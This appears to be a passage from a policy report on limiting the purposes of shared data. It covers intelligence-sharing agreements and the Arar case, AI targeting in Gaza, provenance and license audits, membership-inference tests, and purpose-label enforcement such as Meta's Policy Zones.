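These duties are fairly specific. The rule on identities even covers context, so the unit could not write "the mayor of a large city in Texas" in place of a name. But almost all the information about compliance would come from the unit itself. The NSA promised to train the Israelis every year and to check a sample of the transferred files for US persons. Those checks could reveal that the NSA had sent something it shouldn't have, but not what Israeli analysts did with the files afterwards. The unit had agreed in March 2009 to the principle of protecting US persons, but the two sides had still not scheduled more formal training when they drew up the memorandum.

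The agreement has no legal force. Under one clause, it does not create "any legally enforceable rights" and is not a binding instrument under international law. Another clause commits both sides to settle disputes by discussion and not to try to enforce the terms in any domestic, foreign or international court. If the unit kept an American's name for five years, the NSA could complain or end the arrangement by written notice, but the American could do nothing and would probably never find out.

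The agreement also protects people from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, because the NSA had promised those countries similar safeguards. It does not protect people from other countries. If a woman in Chicago calls her brother in Gaza, the unit must hide her name in its reports but may include his. The one-year limit does not apply to files about him either.

The strictest rule requires the unit to destroy any intercepted call by an American government official, whatever the official's rank. The unit may keep a private citizen's identity for a year. It may process communications that merely mention American officials' policies or views, but only for purposes unrelated to spying on the United States. No clause restricts using the data to choose whom to arrest or bomb. Other agreements may contain such a restriction, and it is not publicly known whether this agreement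 is still in force.

### The Arar case

On September 26, 2002, American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, as he changed planes in New York. They sent him by way of Jordan to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. He did not get home for a year. A Canadian public inquiry led by the judge Dennis O'Connor reported in 2006 that it had found no evidence that Arar had committed any offense.

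According to the inquiry's *Analysis and Recommendations*, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had noticed Arar a year earlier, when he met a man it was investigating, Abdullah Almalki, at a café in Ottawa. The two walked in the rain and talked for 20 minutes. Arar had also named Almalki as an emergency contact on a rental application. O'Connor thought this justified looking into Arar. Almalki was never charged, according to the report.

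The RCMP then gave American agencies its entire database from the investigation. RCMP policy required officers to screen information for relevance, reliability and personal details, and to attach written caveats, but they did neither. They also asked American customs to watch for Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh, whom they described without any basis as "Islamic Extremist individuals" suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Most of the officers in the unit had no experience of national security cases, and their superiors' directions on sharing were unclear and sometimes misleading.

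O'Connor concluded that the Americans "very likely" relied on RCMP information when they decided to detain Arar and send him to Syria. He had to infer this because the American, Jordanian and Syrian governments declined to give evidence. He found no evidence that Canadian officials had taken part in the decision.

Nobody can know whether caveats would have stopped the Americans from deporting Arar to Syria. O'Connor found only that leaving them out increased the risk of a use the RCMP would not have approved. A caveat limiting the file to criminal investigation would have given the Americans a reason to call Ottawa before deporting him, and the RCMP a chance to object or to correct its description. Officials determined to deport him might have ignored it. Screening would probably have been more useful, because it could have caught the false description before the file was shared, while a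 caveat would not itself have corrected it.

Bad information also came into Canada. In November 2002 the foreign ministry received a summary of a statement that Arar had made in Syrian custody. The ministry passed it to the RCMP and to CSIS, Canada's civilian security intelligence agency, without telling them that the statement was likely a product of torture. The summary made some officials more suspicious of Arar. A note on where the statement came from and how it was obtained could have prevented that.

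The inquiry recommended in its *List of Recommendations Arising from Factual Inquiry* that caveats state who may use the information, what restrictions apply and whom to contact about changing them. It also proposed independent review of the RCMP's sharing. Canada apologized to Arar in 2007 and paid him C$10.5 million. The United States kept him on its watch list anyway, and American officials said they had their own information about him. Canada had no way to remove him from that list, even though it could withdraw its own accusation.

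### When a supplier distrusts the recipient

In the second half of 2024, American intelligence officials cut off Israel's access to live video from a drone over Gaza, which Israel had used to look for hostages and Hamas militants. Banco and Landay (2025), in *US briefly withheld some intelligence from Israel during Biden era*, cite unnamed sources who said the cutoff lasted at least a few days. Officials doubted Israel's assurances that it would follow the law of war and worried that Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, was mistreating Palestinian prisoners. They also restricted how Israel could use certain intelligence to pursue important military targets. Israel had to give new assurances for any change of use.

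The video resumed after Israel promised to follow American rules. It is not publicly known whether Israel changed its conduct. In the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, intelligence officials proposed a more formal cutoff of some intelligence because they had grown more concerned about war crimes. Biden refused. His lawyers had determined that Israel was not violating international law, and he expected the incoming Trump administration to renew the partnership anyway.

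**Boat strikes, 2025.** For years, Britain helped an American-led task force in Florida find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. The US Coast Guard stopped the boats, seized the drugs and detained the crews. In September 2025 the American military began destroying such boats and killing the people aboard, so intelligence on a boat's location could now be used to target it. According to unnamed sources quoted in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025), British officials considered the strikes illegal and stopped sending intelligence on suspected boats. Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told the Americans not to use its intelligence for the strikes.

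Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report about Britain false. In December, a British minister, Lord Hanson, told the House of Lords that the intelligence frameworks with the United States and other close partners continued, and that both countries' foreign ministers had dismissed the reports (Hansard, *United States*, 2025). His answer does not settle the matter, because a framework can continue after a government has closed one channel within it. Lord Hanson also said that Britain was not involved in the strikes. Defense ministry records later showed that British personnel had served on American warships in the Caribbean during the strikes (Overton, *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*, 2026). The records don't prove that those personnel took part, but a country can help an ally in ways other than sharing intelligence.

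Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, publicly ordered his security forces to suspend communications with American agencies, but within two days he had in effect replaced the ban with a condition. Colombia Reports' *Colombia walks back threat to end intelligence sharing with US* (2025) quotes his new position, which was that American agencies could have intelligence if it was guaranteed to lead to seizures and arrests without risking lives. His interior minister blamed the press for misinterpreting him.

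The Dutch restrictions began before the argument over the boats became public and had other causes. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they now decided case by case what to tell the Americans, citing the politicization of intelligence and human rights violations (DutchNews, *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US*, 2025). Neither could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens was still reaching the United States.

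In December 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that the United States had promised not to use information gathered jointly for the Florida task force in US strikes on boats (Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2025), in Dutch). The government relied on this promise and did not explain how anyone would check it. The task force is part of US Southern Command, the military command for the region, so the people who received the information and the people planning strikes worked for the same organization. In January 2026 the Netherlands withdrew its ship from the joint mission. It would keep sharing information, but not for operations that could lead to lethal force at sea, according to DutchNews' *Dutch scale back Caribbean drugs ops cooperation with the US* (2026).

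The suppliers had legal reasons to be careful. Under a general rule of international law, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act shares responsibility if the same obligation binds both. In Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman argue that the strikes were unlawful killings and that after 20 of them no supplier could claim ignorance. They doubt that diplomatic assurances would reduce the risk enough. The American government maintains that the strikes comply with the law of armed conflict. If Schmitt and his colleagues are right, a supplier has its own reason to care about the people on the boats, not just about protecting its source.

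### What withholding can and cannot do

In all these cases, the supplier's main sanction was to withhold data it had not yet sent. A supplier can ask for the return of data it has already shared, but it cannot search a foreign service's computers for copies, and the courts in that country are unlikely to help.

The effect of cutting off shared data depends on how quickly the data loses its value. Live video loses most of its use within hours of a cutoff, since people and vehicles move. A boat's position is useful for perhaps a day or two. A database of fingerprints, or of who telephoned whom, may help the recipient for years. The supplier therefore has the least power after it has sent a large dataset that stays useful for a long time, which is also when misuse could affect the most people.

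A state can also use the same sanction for purposes unrelated to data misuse. In October 2026 the Trump administration reportedly threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine unless it ended its strikes on Russian energy sites (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskiy then said that the Americans had briefly interrupted intelligence needed to detect ballistic missile attacks (EconoTimes, *US Resumes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine After Brief Pause*, 2026). Rubio denied any pause (Euronews, *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). A month earlier, an Israeli official had announced that Israel would reduce intelligence cooperation with Britain in response to a boycott aimed at Jewish settlements in the West Bank (Israel National News,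 *National Public Diplomacy Director*, 2026).

### The case for barter

Intelligence officers can reasonably argue that promises about shared intelligence have value even when they can't be enforced. No service can collect everything it needs, so services expect to keep trading, and a recipient that misuses intelligence may get less in future. The *Quiet Rebalance* essay likens the system to pipes and valves, in which a worried supplier narrows one flow instead of breaking off relations. After the Snowden leaks revealed that German intelligence had helped the NSA monitor European officials, Germany temporarily halted some surveillance for the Americans. It resumed after the Americans accepted stricter terms, including more documentation and auditing, without a court order.

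Barter also gets results faster than litigation. The officials who cut off the drone video got new assurances from Israel within the year, while the Medicaid lawsuit was still going on more than a year after the states sued.

The threat's effect depends on how likely the supplier is to notice misuse and how much the recipient values what the supplier would then withhold. Suppose misuse is worth 10 units to the recipient and the supplier has a 5% chance of noticing it. The threat deters a calculating recipient only if the loss would be worth more than 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. If the supplier would narrow only one flow, worth 50, the expected loss is 2.5 and the recipient still gains from misuse. Restrictions over the boats were politically easy for Britain because they left the rest of the relationship intact, but that also made them a mild penalty.

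A supplier's threat to punish a breach is also weaker when it depends on the recipient. In 2017 President Trump told Russian officials about highly sensitive counterterrorism intelligence from a Middle Eastern partner, which news reports identified as Israel. Yet US and Israeli services reportedly cooperated very closely during Trump's first term, according to McBrien. Israel may have quietly withheld some intelligence, but it had strong reasons not to punish its most important ally.

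Even when barter works, it enforces only the conditions the supplier cares about. Services will probably work hard to protect their sources because losing one hurts them directly. The brother in Gaza has nothing to trade, so his protection depends on whether the NSA, or someone with power over it, chooses to ask for it.

### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has put some legal limits on suppliers. It hears cases against members of the Council of Europe, which include Britain and Sweden but not the United States or Israel. On May 25, 2021, it decided two challenges to bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. A state that sends such material abroad must have collected and stored it in line with the European Convention on Human Rights, and must also meet four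 conditions:

1. National law must set out clearly when a transfer may take place.
2. The sending state must ensure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse, including secure storage and limits on passing the material on.
3. Material that needs special confidentiality, such as a journalist's communications with a source, requires stronger safeguards.
4. An independent body must be able to supervise transfers.

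The court ruled against Sweden partly because Swedish law did not require the intelligence service to consider people's privacy before sending material abroad. The service could have passed on highly personal information of almost no intelligence value. Britain's interception system had other faults, but the court found its safeguards for transfers sufficient.

These conditions go further than the NSA memorandum because they require independent supervision and protect people of any nationality whose communications the state has intercepted. But the court did not require the recipient's protections to match the sender's, or a fresh assurance before every transfer. Both cases concerned the rules in general, so the court did not trace what happened to anybody's data after it left the country. People whose intercepted calls have gone abroad would rarely know enough to bring a case about their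 own data.

### Shared intelligence and AI targeting

Military AI decision systems can combine data from many sources to suggest whom or what to attack. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes reports that Israel used AI and surveillance tools to help make such decisions in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that one system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), in the same magazine, argues that AI generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

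The United States helped Israel locate Hamas leaders, as the chair of the House Intelligence Committee said on television in December 2023. In earlier years, the NSA had sent raw intercepts to the Israeli signals unit. In March 2025, *The Guardian* and *+972* reported that the same unit had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. It is not known whether any American material went into that model or into Lavender.

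American practice is also hard to assess. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask the Defense Department about its use of AI for targeting and its protections for civilians.

Caveats suit reports that people read. An analyst who sees "not for use in lethal operations" above a paragraph about a named man knows that the restriction applies to that information. Raw intercepts, however, may arrive by the million under a single condition. If the recipient combines them with its own and trains a model, the model produces a score for a phone number without a caveat. The person using that phone may never have appeared in the shared data.

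Suppose a foreign supplier contributes 2 million of the 10 million messages used to train a model, which then flags 5,000 phones. The recipient could retrain the model without those messages to find out which flags depend on them. If the new model flags 4,400 of the same phones, the other 600 may depend on the supplier's messages, although some may differ only because training involves chance. Only the recipient can run this test, and it has little reason to do so. The supplier also cannot withdraw a dataset it has handed over, whereas a cloud storage company can cut off a customer, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

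The memorandum's clauses would do little to prevent such training. Training a model to score Palestinians does not target a US person, and it does not reveal an American's identity in a report as long as the unit removes the name before sending the results elsewhere. The one-year limit applies to files containing identities, and the two sides could argue about whether a trained model is such a file.

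A supplier could write a better condition that forbids training without its consent, or that requires the recipient to store the supplied data separately and keep a version of the model trained without it. It could also answer individual questions instead of sending the raw data, as the insurer might do with the fraud unit. The supplier could then refuse individual uses, but it would also learn whom its partner was looking for, which the partner might not accept.

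## Recording and checking where data came from

A condition such as "no training without our consent" is useful only if someone can find out which models used the data. Finding out requires both provenance and lineage records. The insurer also needs both to answer a member who asks where her claims data went.

### How a provenance record works

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) uses the word "provenance" for lineage as well, and describes both with three types of thing:

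- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a trained model.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities, such as joining two tables.
- An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

The "fixed aspects" matter for data that changes. The insurer's claims table grows every night, so the record should treat each extract as a separate entity. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a model used the table before or after the insurer removed the children's records.

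Suppose the fraud unit has two sources. Source A is an extract of claims, and source B is a public register of companies. Its record contains three activities:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join, March 3 | A and B | Merged table C | Analyst, for the fraud unit |
| Training, March 10 | C | Model 1 | Analyst, for the fraud unit |
| Training, March 12 | B | Model 2 | Contractor, for the fraud unit |

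As a graph, arrows run from A and B into the join, from the join to C, from C into the first training run, and from that run to Model 1. Another path runs from B through the second training run to Model 2. To find out which models used source A, the insurer follows the arrows forward:

1. Only the join used A.
2. The join generated C.
3. The training run on March 10 used C and generated Model 1.
4. No activity used Model 1, so the search ends there.

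The answer is Model 1. Its training run did not read A directly, so a list of each model's immediate inputs would not have shown the connection. In a real organization, the search would branch many times, through copies, monthly summaries and models trained on other models' output.

W3C warns that such a path does not prove that one thing derives from another. For example, a painter may mix a color that never reaches the canvas. In the same way, the training run may have loaded table C but ignored every column that came from the claims. The search therefore finds the models that could depend on A. That is usually enough for purpose limitation, because loading members' claims to train a model is already a use that the fraud unit must justify.

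PROV's core has no relation for permission, but it allows extra attributes. The insurer could attach the note "collected to pay claims and detect fraud" to source A, though table C would not inherit it unless software copied it.

A record in this format can also be wrong. *The PROV Data Model*, in the prov documentation, explains that PROV captures somebody's account of what happened, and that two conflicting accounts can both be valid. If the analyst used A but enters B, the software will accept the entry.

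### What the common tools record

Several tools record parts of this graph, and they differ most in whether they cover permitted uses.

| Tool | What it records | Permitted uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers about why and how someone collected a dataset, and what is in it | Yes, in prose |
| OpenLineage | Each run of a data pipeline, with its input and output tables | Not as a core field |
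| Signed manifest | A list of files, a code that identifies the contents of each, and a signature | Only if the signer adds them |
| C2PA | The origin and edits of a photo, video or other media file | Optionally, whether AI training is allowed |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's source, history and conditions of use | Yes, including license and intended use |

A person fills in a datasheet, typically once, so it can explain what the insurer told its members but soon falls behind what analysts do. With OpenLineage, an open standard for pipeline software, the software reports each run automatically, so the record keeps up with the analysts' work. However, that record goes back only to the first table the pipeline read, so it doesn't include what members were told.

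The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its standards for data that moves between organizations. The standards include fields for the license, the intended use and the location of any consent documents. They come closest to what is needed for purpose limitation, although sellers can fill in these fields vaguely, just as controllers can with their stated purposes.

A signed manifest lists a hash for each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing one digit in the file changes the hash. The insurer can sign the list so the fraud unit can check that the files came from the insurer and that nobody altered them on the way. Saving a file in another format also changes its hash, so a search by hash could have found exact copies of the stray Medicaid file under any name, but not a spreadsheet of 300 rows cut from it.

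C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed history, called content credentials, to a media file. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends these credentials. It also quotes a warning that the metadata alone cannot establish whether content is true.

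The guidance covers much more than media files. It recommends that organizations keep provenance records in a signed database where staff can add entries but cannot change old ones. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. Buyers of datasets or models should consider requiring a formal certificate that the material contains no known compromised data.

These measures address tampering, especially "poisoned" data that an attacker has altered to change how a model behaves. They do much less to prevent secondary use, because a signature shows that data is intact, but not that its holder is allowed to use it. A permanent database also conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. The guidance says that organizations may need to delete older material. The insurer could delete the claims file and keep only the entry showing that it existed, who received it and when they erased it.

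### How accurate the records are

The best measurements of accuracy concern the licenses of public datasets. A license deals mainly with copyright, so it is not a purpose statement under the GDPR, but for many public datasets it is the only statement of what people may do with the data.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. On the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the licenses were "unspecified." The auditors reduced this share to 30% by checking papers and the creators' own pages, so much of the missing information existed but was not recorded on the hosting sites. Of the Hugging Face licenses they analyzed, 66% were in a different category of use from the one the creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

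Later audits have followed licenses from datasets to models and then to applications. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined datasets, models and applications labeled with three common permissive licenses, which allow almost any use but require people to pass on the license text and copyright notice. The text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Application developers have long-standing conventions for license files, and tools that check them, so better habits and tools could probably improve the records for data too.

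*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared license. Among the chains with a license at every step, permissive terms were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while each category of license with stricter obligations was kept in less than 7%.

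The 95.1% is weak evidence of careful record-keeping, because a developer who labels everything permissive out of habit will preserve permissive licenses by accident and erase restrictive ones. Developers were especially likely to drop restrictions on use at the last step. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a type of license that can forbid uses such as surveillance, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it did not keep that type of license.

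The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a dataset with no license led to a model with a definite one. ImageNet-1K, an image collection widely used in computer vision, reached 1,709 applications this way. Clarifying the rights to a few dozen or a few hundred such datasets would do more good than asking thousands of application developers to investigate.

These audits probably don't describe the average model, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and models that don't declare it cannot appear in a chain. Jewitt and colleagues tracked license labels, not legal rights, so a changed label does not always mean that someone broke the license. The figures also don't show how well an insurer or a tax agency documents its private data.

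An inaccurate record of where data came from can be expensive. The dataset Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under a permissive license that no rights holder had granted. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that the AI company's training on books was fair use under American copyright law, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, which the court approved in July 2026.

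### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make part of the provenance record compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Providers' data governance practices must cover how they collected the data, where it originated and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection," according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*. The duty covers training, validation and test data, or only test data if the system involves no trained model.

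The GDPR, not Article 10, governs whether the new use must be compatible with the original purpose. But a provider that must record "collected to pay medical bills" beside a dataset for a police model will find it harder to overlook the mismatch. Article 10 doesn't require the provider to publish this record, so the members whose claims trained the model would not normally see it.

The 2026 amendments postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many in policing, employment and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The legislature postponed the rules because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready, which made compliance more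 burdensome than expected, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Developers who wait until the deadline may struggle to satisfy Article 10. A model released in December 2027 may use insurance claims from 2019, and the people who remember what the insurer told its members that year may have left.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, already have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data using an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the large public datasets used, describe private ones, and disclose whether the provider trained on data from users of its own services. It must also name the top 10% of the web domains the provider collected material from (for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is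 fewer). A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added and refers readers to the original summary.

The summaries will help newspapers more than patients. If a large developer collected text from a million domains, it would have to name 100,000 and could leave out the other 900,000, which would probably include a small forum for people recovering from addiction. The template also has no entry for why the data was first collected.

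*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Providers of new models had been required to publish these summaries since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the requirement until August 2, 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

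### Testing a claim against the model itself

If the provenance records are missing or nobody trusts them, an outsider can look for traces of the data in the model. The best-known method, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to fit their training records better than other records. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognize the difference. They showed that models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon could be vulnerable, and their test data included hospital discharge records.

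Detecting a difference is easier than proving to a judge that a record was used for training. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu found that membership inference tests often wrongly flag records that resemble a training record. The test may not distinguish between two members who are the same age, see the same doctor and take the same drugs. If the insurer accused the police of training on one member's claims, the police could show that the test also flagged people whose records they had never held.

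Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, that an outsider cannot measure the test's false positive rate, which is how often it would flag a model that had not used the data. Evidence is convincing only if this rate is low. Measuring it requires knowing how the same model would behave if its developer had left the data out, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training set and cannot afford to retrain a large commercial model.

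The usual substitute is to try the test on data too new for the model to have seen, but newer data also differs in other ways. If the insurer compared claims from 2023 with claims from 2026, the test might detect only a change in billing codes. Published error rates have a similar weakness when they come from laboratory models, whose makers knew exactly what was in the training set.

Dataset inference pools evidence from a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive, which can make a weak signal clearer. It may also compare the collection with similar material that its owner never released, such as unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what other people write. A model may have learned an article's content from pages that discussed it, even if its developer never used the article. This objection matters less for claims records, which nobody publishes.

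Zhang and colleagues do accept tests based on planted markers. The owner picks a marker at random from a set of possibilities, puts it in the data before sharing, and later checks how the model ranks it against the alternatives. If the model never used the data, every alternative was equally likely to have been the planted one. For a set of *N* possible markers, the probability that the planted one ranks in the top *k* by chance is at most

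*k* / *N*.

The insurer could write 10,000 fictitious member histories, pick one at random and add it to the fraud unit's extract, marked as a confirmed fraud. It would keep this member out of its payment system. If it later got access to a police model, it could run all 10,000 histories through it. If the insurer concluded that the model had used its data only when the planted history had one of the ten highest fraud scores, the chance of a false accusation would be at most 10/10,000, or 0.1%. By planting a different history in each recipient's copy, the insurer could also tell whether the police model's data came from the fraud unit or the hospital.

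A low rank would not rule out that the police trained the model on the insurer's data. One invented member among a million records may have no detectable effect on the model, or someone may have removed that record while cleaning the data. The insurer also has to add markers before it shares the file, so it can't use them to check data it has already sent.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a hidden random pattern that the owner adds throughout the data. The other is getting the model to reproduce long passages that it could hardly have produced by chance. The second works for some language models but is of little use against a model that only outputs a fraud score.

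The argument against membership inference is weaker for a small AI decision system under official investigation. A regulator with the fraud unit's code and data could retrain the model hundreds of times, with and without certain claims, and measure the test's error rate directly. But with that much access, it could often just look for the claims in the training table. Retraining would be worthwhile mainly if the regulator suspected the unit had handed over an incomplete table.

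### Where the trail breaks

Manual exports are probably the simplest way to lose track of where data came from. Suppose the analyst saves merged table C as a spreadsheet and uses it to train Model 3 on a laptop. The pipeline software records none of this. The search for models that used source A still returns only Model 1, with no sign that the answer is incomplete.

A derived table can hide its source even when everyone works inside the system. The fraud unit might calculate how many doctors each member sees per year and save the result as "member_features." A colleague who finds the table a year later may regard it as the unit's own statistics and never learn that members supplied the underlying facts to get their bills paid.

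Metadata also disappears when people convert files. A screenshot of a photograph carries none of the original's content credentials, and it looks the same as a picture that never had any. Missing credentials are therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing.

A buyer's record of purchased data may begin with the invoice. If the fraud unit buys old addresses from a data broker, it can record the seller, the date and the price. But the broker may have bought the addresses from three other companies, one of which collected them from people entering a prize draw. A certificate that the data has not been tampered with would not show these earlier sources.

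A small chance of losing the data's original terms at each handover adds up. If each handover preserves them 90% of the time, they survive five handovers about 59% of the time.

An organization can catch some of these gaps by searching backward from a list of every model in use, requiring a complete path from each one to a source with known terms. The forward search from source A could not find Model 3, but the backward search would flag it as soon as the unit put it to work, because it would have no such path. The organization could then refuse to run the model until someone explained where it came from.

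Even a complete record doesn't prevent misuse. If the analyst sends table C to the police through the official system, the log will show the time, the recipient and the analyst's name. The insurer can use that entry to demand deletion and to find out which models the police trained on the table. But the police will already have the claims, because the logging software recorded the transfer without checking whether it was allowed.

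## Enforcing purposes in software

Some software checks the purpose of a data transfer before it happens and can block it. It relies on purpose labels, machine-readable tags that list the data's permitted purposes.

Ordinary access control determines only who may open a table, so it would not stop a fraud analyst from opening the insurer's claims as a favor to a friend in the police.

### From Hippocratic databases to purpose trees

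Four IBM researchers proposed a database built around purposes. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, took the name from the doctors' oath and described their design as a first sketch. In their example, an online bookseller stores with each customer's record the purposes that the customer agreed to. Employees must state a purpose with every query, and the database checks it at three points:

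1. Before running the query, it checks that the employee may act for that purpose and that the purpose requires the fields requested.
2. While running the query, it hides the records of customers who did not agree to the purpose. A query for book recommendations finds Bob's purchases but not Alice's, because she agreed only to the processing of her orders.
3. Before returning the results, it compares the query with earlier ones for the same purpose and flags anything unusual.

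Mallory, a dishonest customer service employee, tries to get around these checks. Mallory first asks for credit card numbers, and the database refuses because customer service doesn't need them. Mallory then asks for every customer's email address. The first two checks allow this query because customer service uses email addresses every day. Only the third might catch it, because the query covers far more customers than usual.

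Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, arranged purposes in a tree, with broad purposes above narrow ones. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows the narrower ones below it, whereas prohibiting a purpose rules out both the narrower ones below it and the broader ones above it. If *A* and *P* are the two sets after these additions, a query with purpose *q* may use the data only if

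*q* ∈ *A* and *q* ∉ *P*.

For example, a customer might allow every use of their data except marketing by other companies. A query whose declared purpose is "marketing" then fails because it could include marketing by other companies, but a query for "administration" succeeds. An employee who declares a broad purpose may therefore have to name a narrower one to get the data.

An organization can attach these labels to a table, a column, a row or a single cell. Cell labels let each insurance member make separate choices about their phone number and address, but they take up more storage. Byun and colleagues did not address where data goes after a query. If an analyst saves permitted rows in a new table, their design does not copy the labels.

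### Checking a job, step by step

Newer systems carry labels forward as people copy and combine data. Suppose the insurer's claims table allows billing and fraud detection, and its table of clinic inspections allows fraud detection and research. The software handles each job, such as a query or a training run, as follows:

1. **Label the data.** The insurer attaches a purpose label to each table, preferably when it creates the table.
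2. **Declare the purpose.** The analyst states what the job is for.
3. **Compare.** The software checks the declared purpose against the label on every table the job reads.
4. **Block or log.** If any label lacks the purpose, the software stops the job. During a trial period it may let the job run and log the conflict instead.
5. **Label the output.** The new table gets only the purposes that all its sources allow.

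For a join of the two tables, the last step gives

{billing, fraud} ∩ {fraud, research} = {fraud}.

| Job | Declared purpose | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send payment reminders | Billing | Claims | Runs |
| Join claims to inspections | Fraud | Both tables | Runs, and the joined table allows only fraud |
| Study treatment quality | Research | Joined table | Blocked, because the claims do not allow research |
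| Look for people addicted to painkillers | Police | Joined table | Blocked |

Someone at the insurer, not the software, has to judge whether a new use is compatible with the old one. That person weighs the five factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, or finds a statute that settles the matter, and then writes the result into the label. If they wrongly add "research" to the claims label, the software will let every research job through.

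### When a label should stop following the data

Labels that pass automatically from source to output can only become stricter. If the fraud unit joins its {fraud} table to one that allows only billing, the result cannot be used for any purpose. Engineers call the spread of unnecessary restrictions "label creep." In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) names it among the main design challenges.

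Suppose the fraud unit uses the joined table to count claims by district and month. The counts inherit the label {fraud}, but the insurer's planning department wants to use them to decide where to open offices. A count for a district with 40,000 members reveals almost nothing about any one member. If the fraud unit also splits the counts by treatment, some will describe a single patient. Both versions have the same label, so a person or a carefully written rule must determine which one the planning department can have.

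Removing a label in this way is called reclassification. It makes the system usable, but it also lets people bypass the system's controls. If an analyst reclassifies a "summary" that still has one row per member, later jobs can use those rows without any purpose check. The insurer could require a second person to approve each reclassification, or allow it automatically only for totals with differential privacy noise.

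The fraud unit's trained model inherits {fraud} from the joined table, and so do the scores it produces. Keeping the label on both is the safer default because it also protects the people whom the model would score, though the police might argue that the insurer should remove it from the model because the model contains no one's claims. The label restricts only jobs that run on the insurer's own systems. Once a copy of the model is on a police server, any limit has to come from a contract, the law or the model itself.

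### Meta's Policy Zones

The largest known deployment of purpose labels is at Meta. The description below, including every figure, comes from the company. Its engineers used to rely on access lists and on checks written into individual programs (Meta, 2024). Access lists required them to keep data for different purposes in separate tables, and the checks needed frequent audits as the code changed. Neither method scaled once a restriction affected dozens of systems.

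Meta's Privacy Aware Infrastructure is a set of tools for finding personal data, tracing where it goes and restricting its use. The part that enforces purposes is called Policy Zones. An engineer labels a source of data, and the software checks each flow from it while the code is running. Engineers start a new restriction in logging mode and deal with each conflict in one of three ways:

- If the use is allowed, they add the label to the destination.
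- If the use is not allowed, they block it.
- If the restricted data doesn't actually reach the destination, they reclassify the flow.

They then switch to enforcement, and the software blocks any new flow that breaks the rule. According to InfoQ (2026), it can instead send the data through an approved route.

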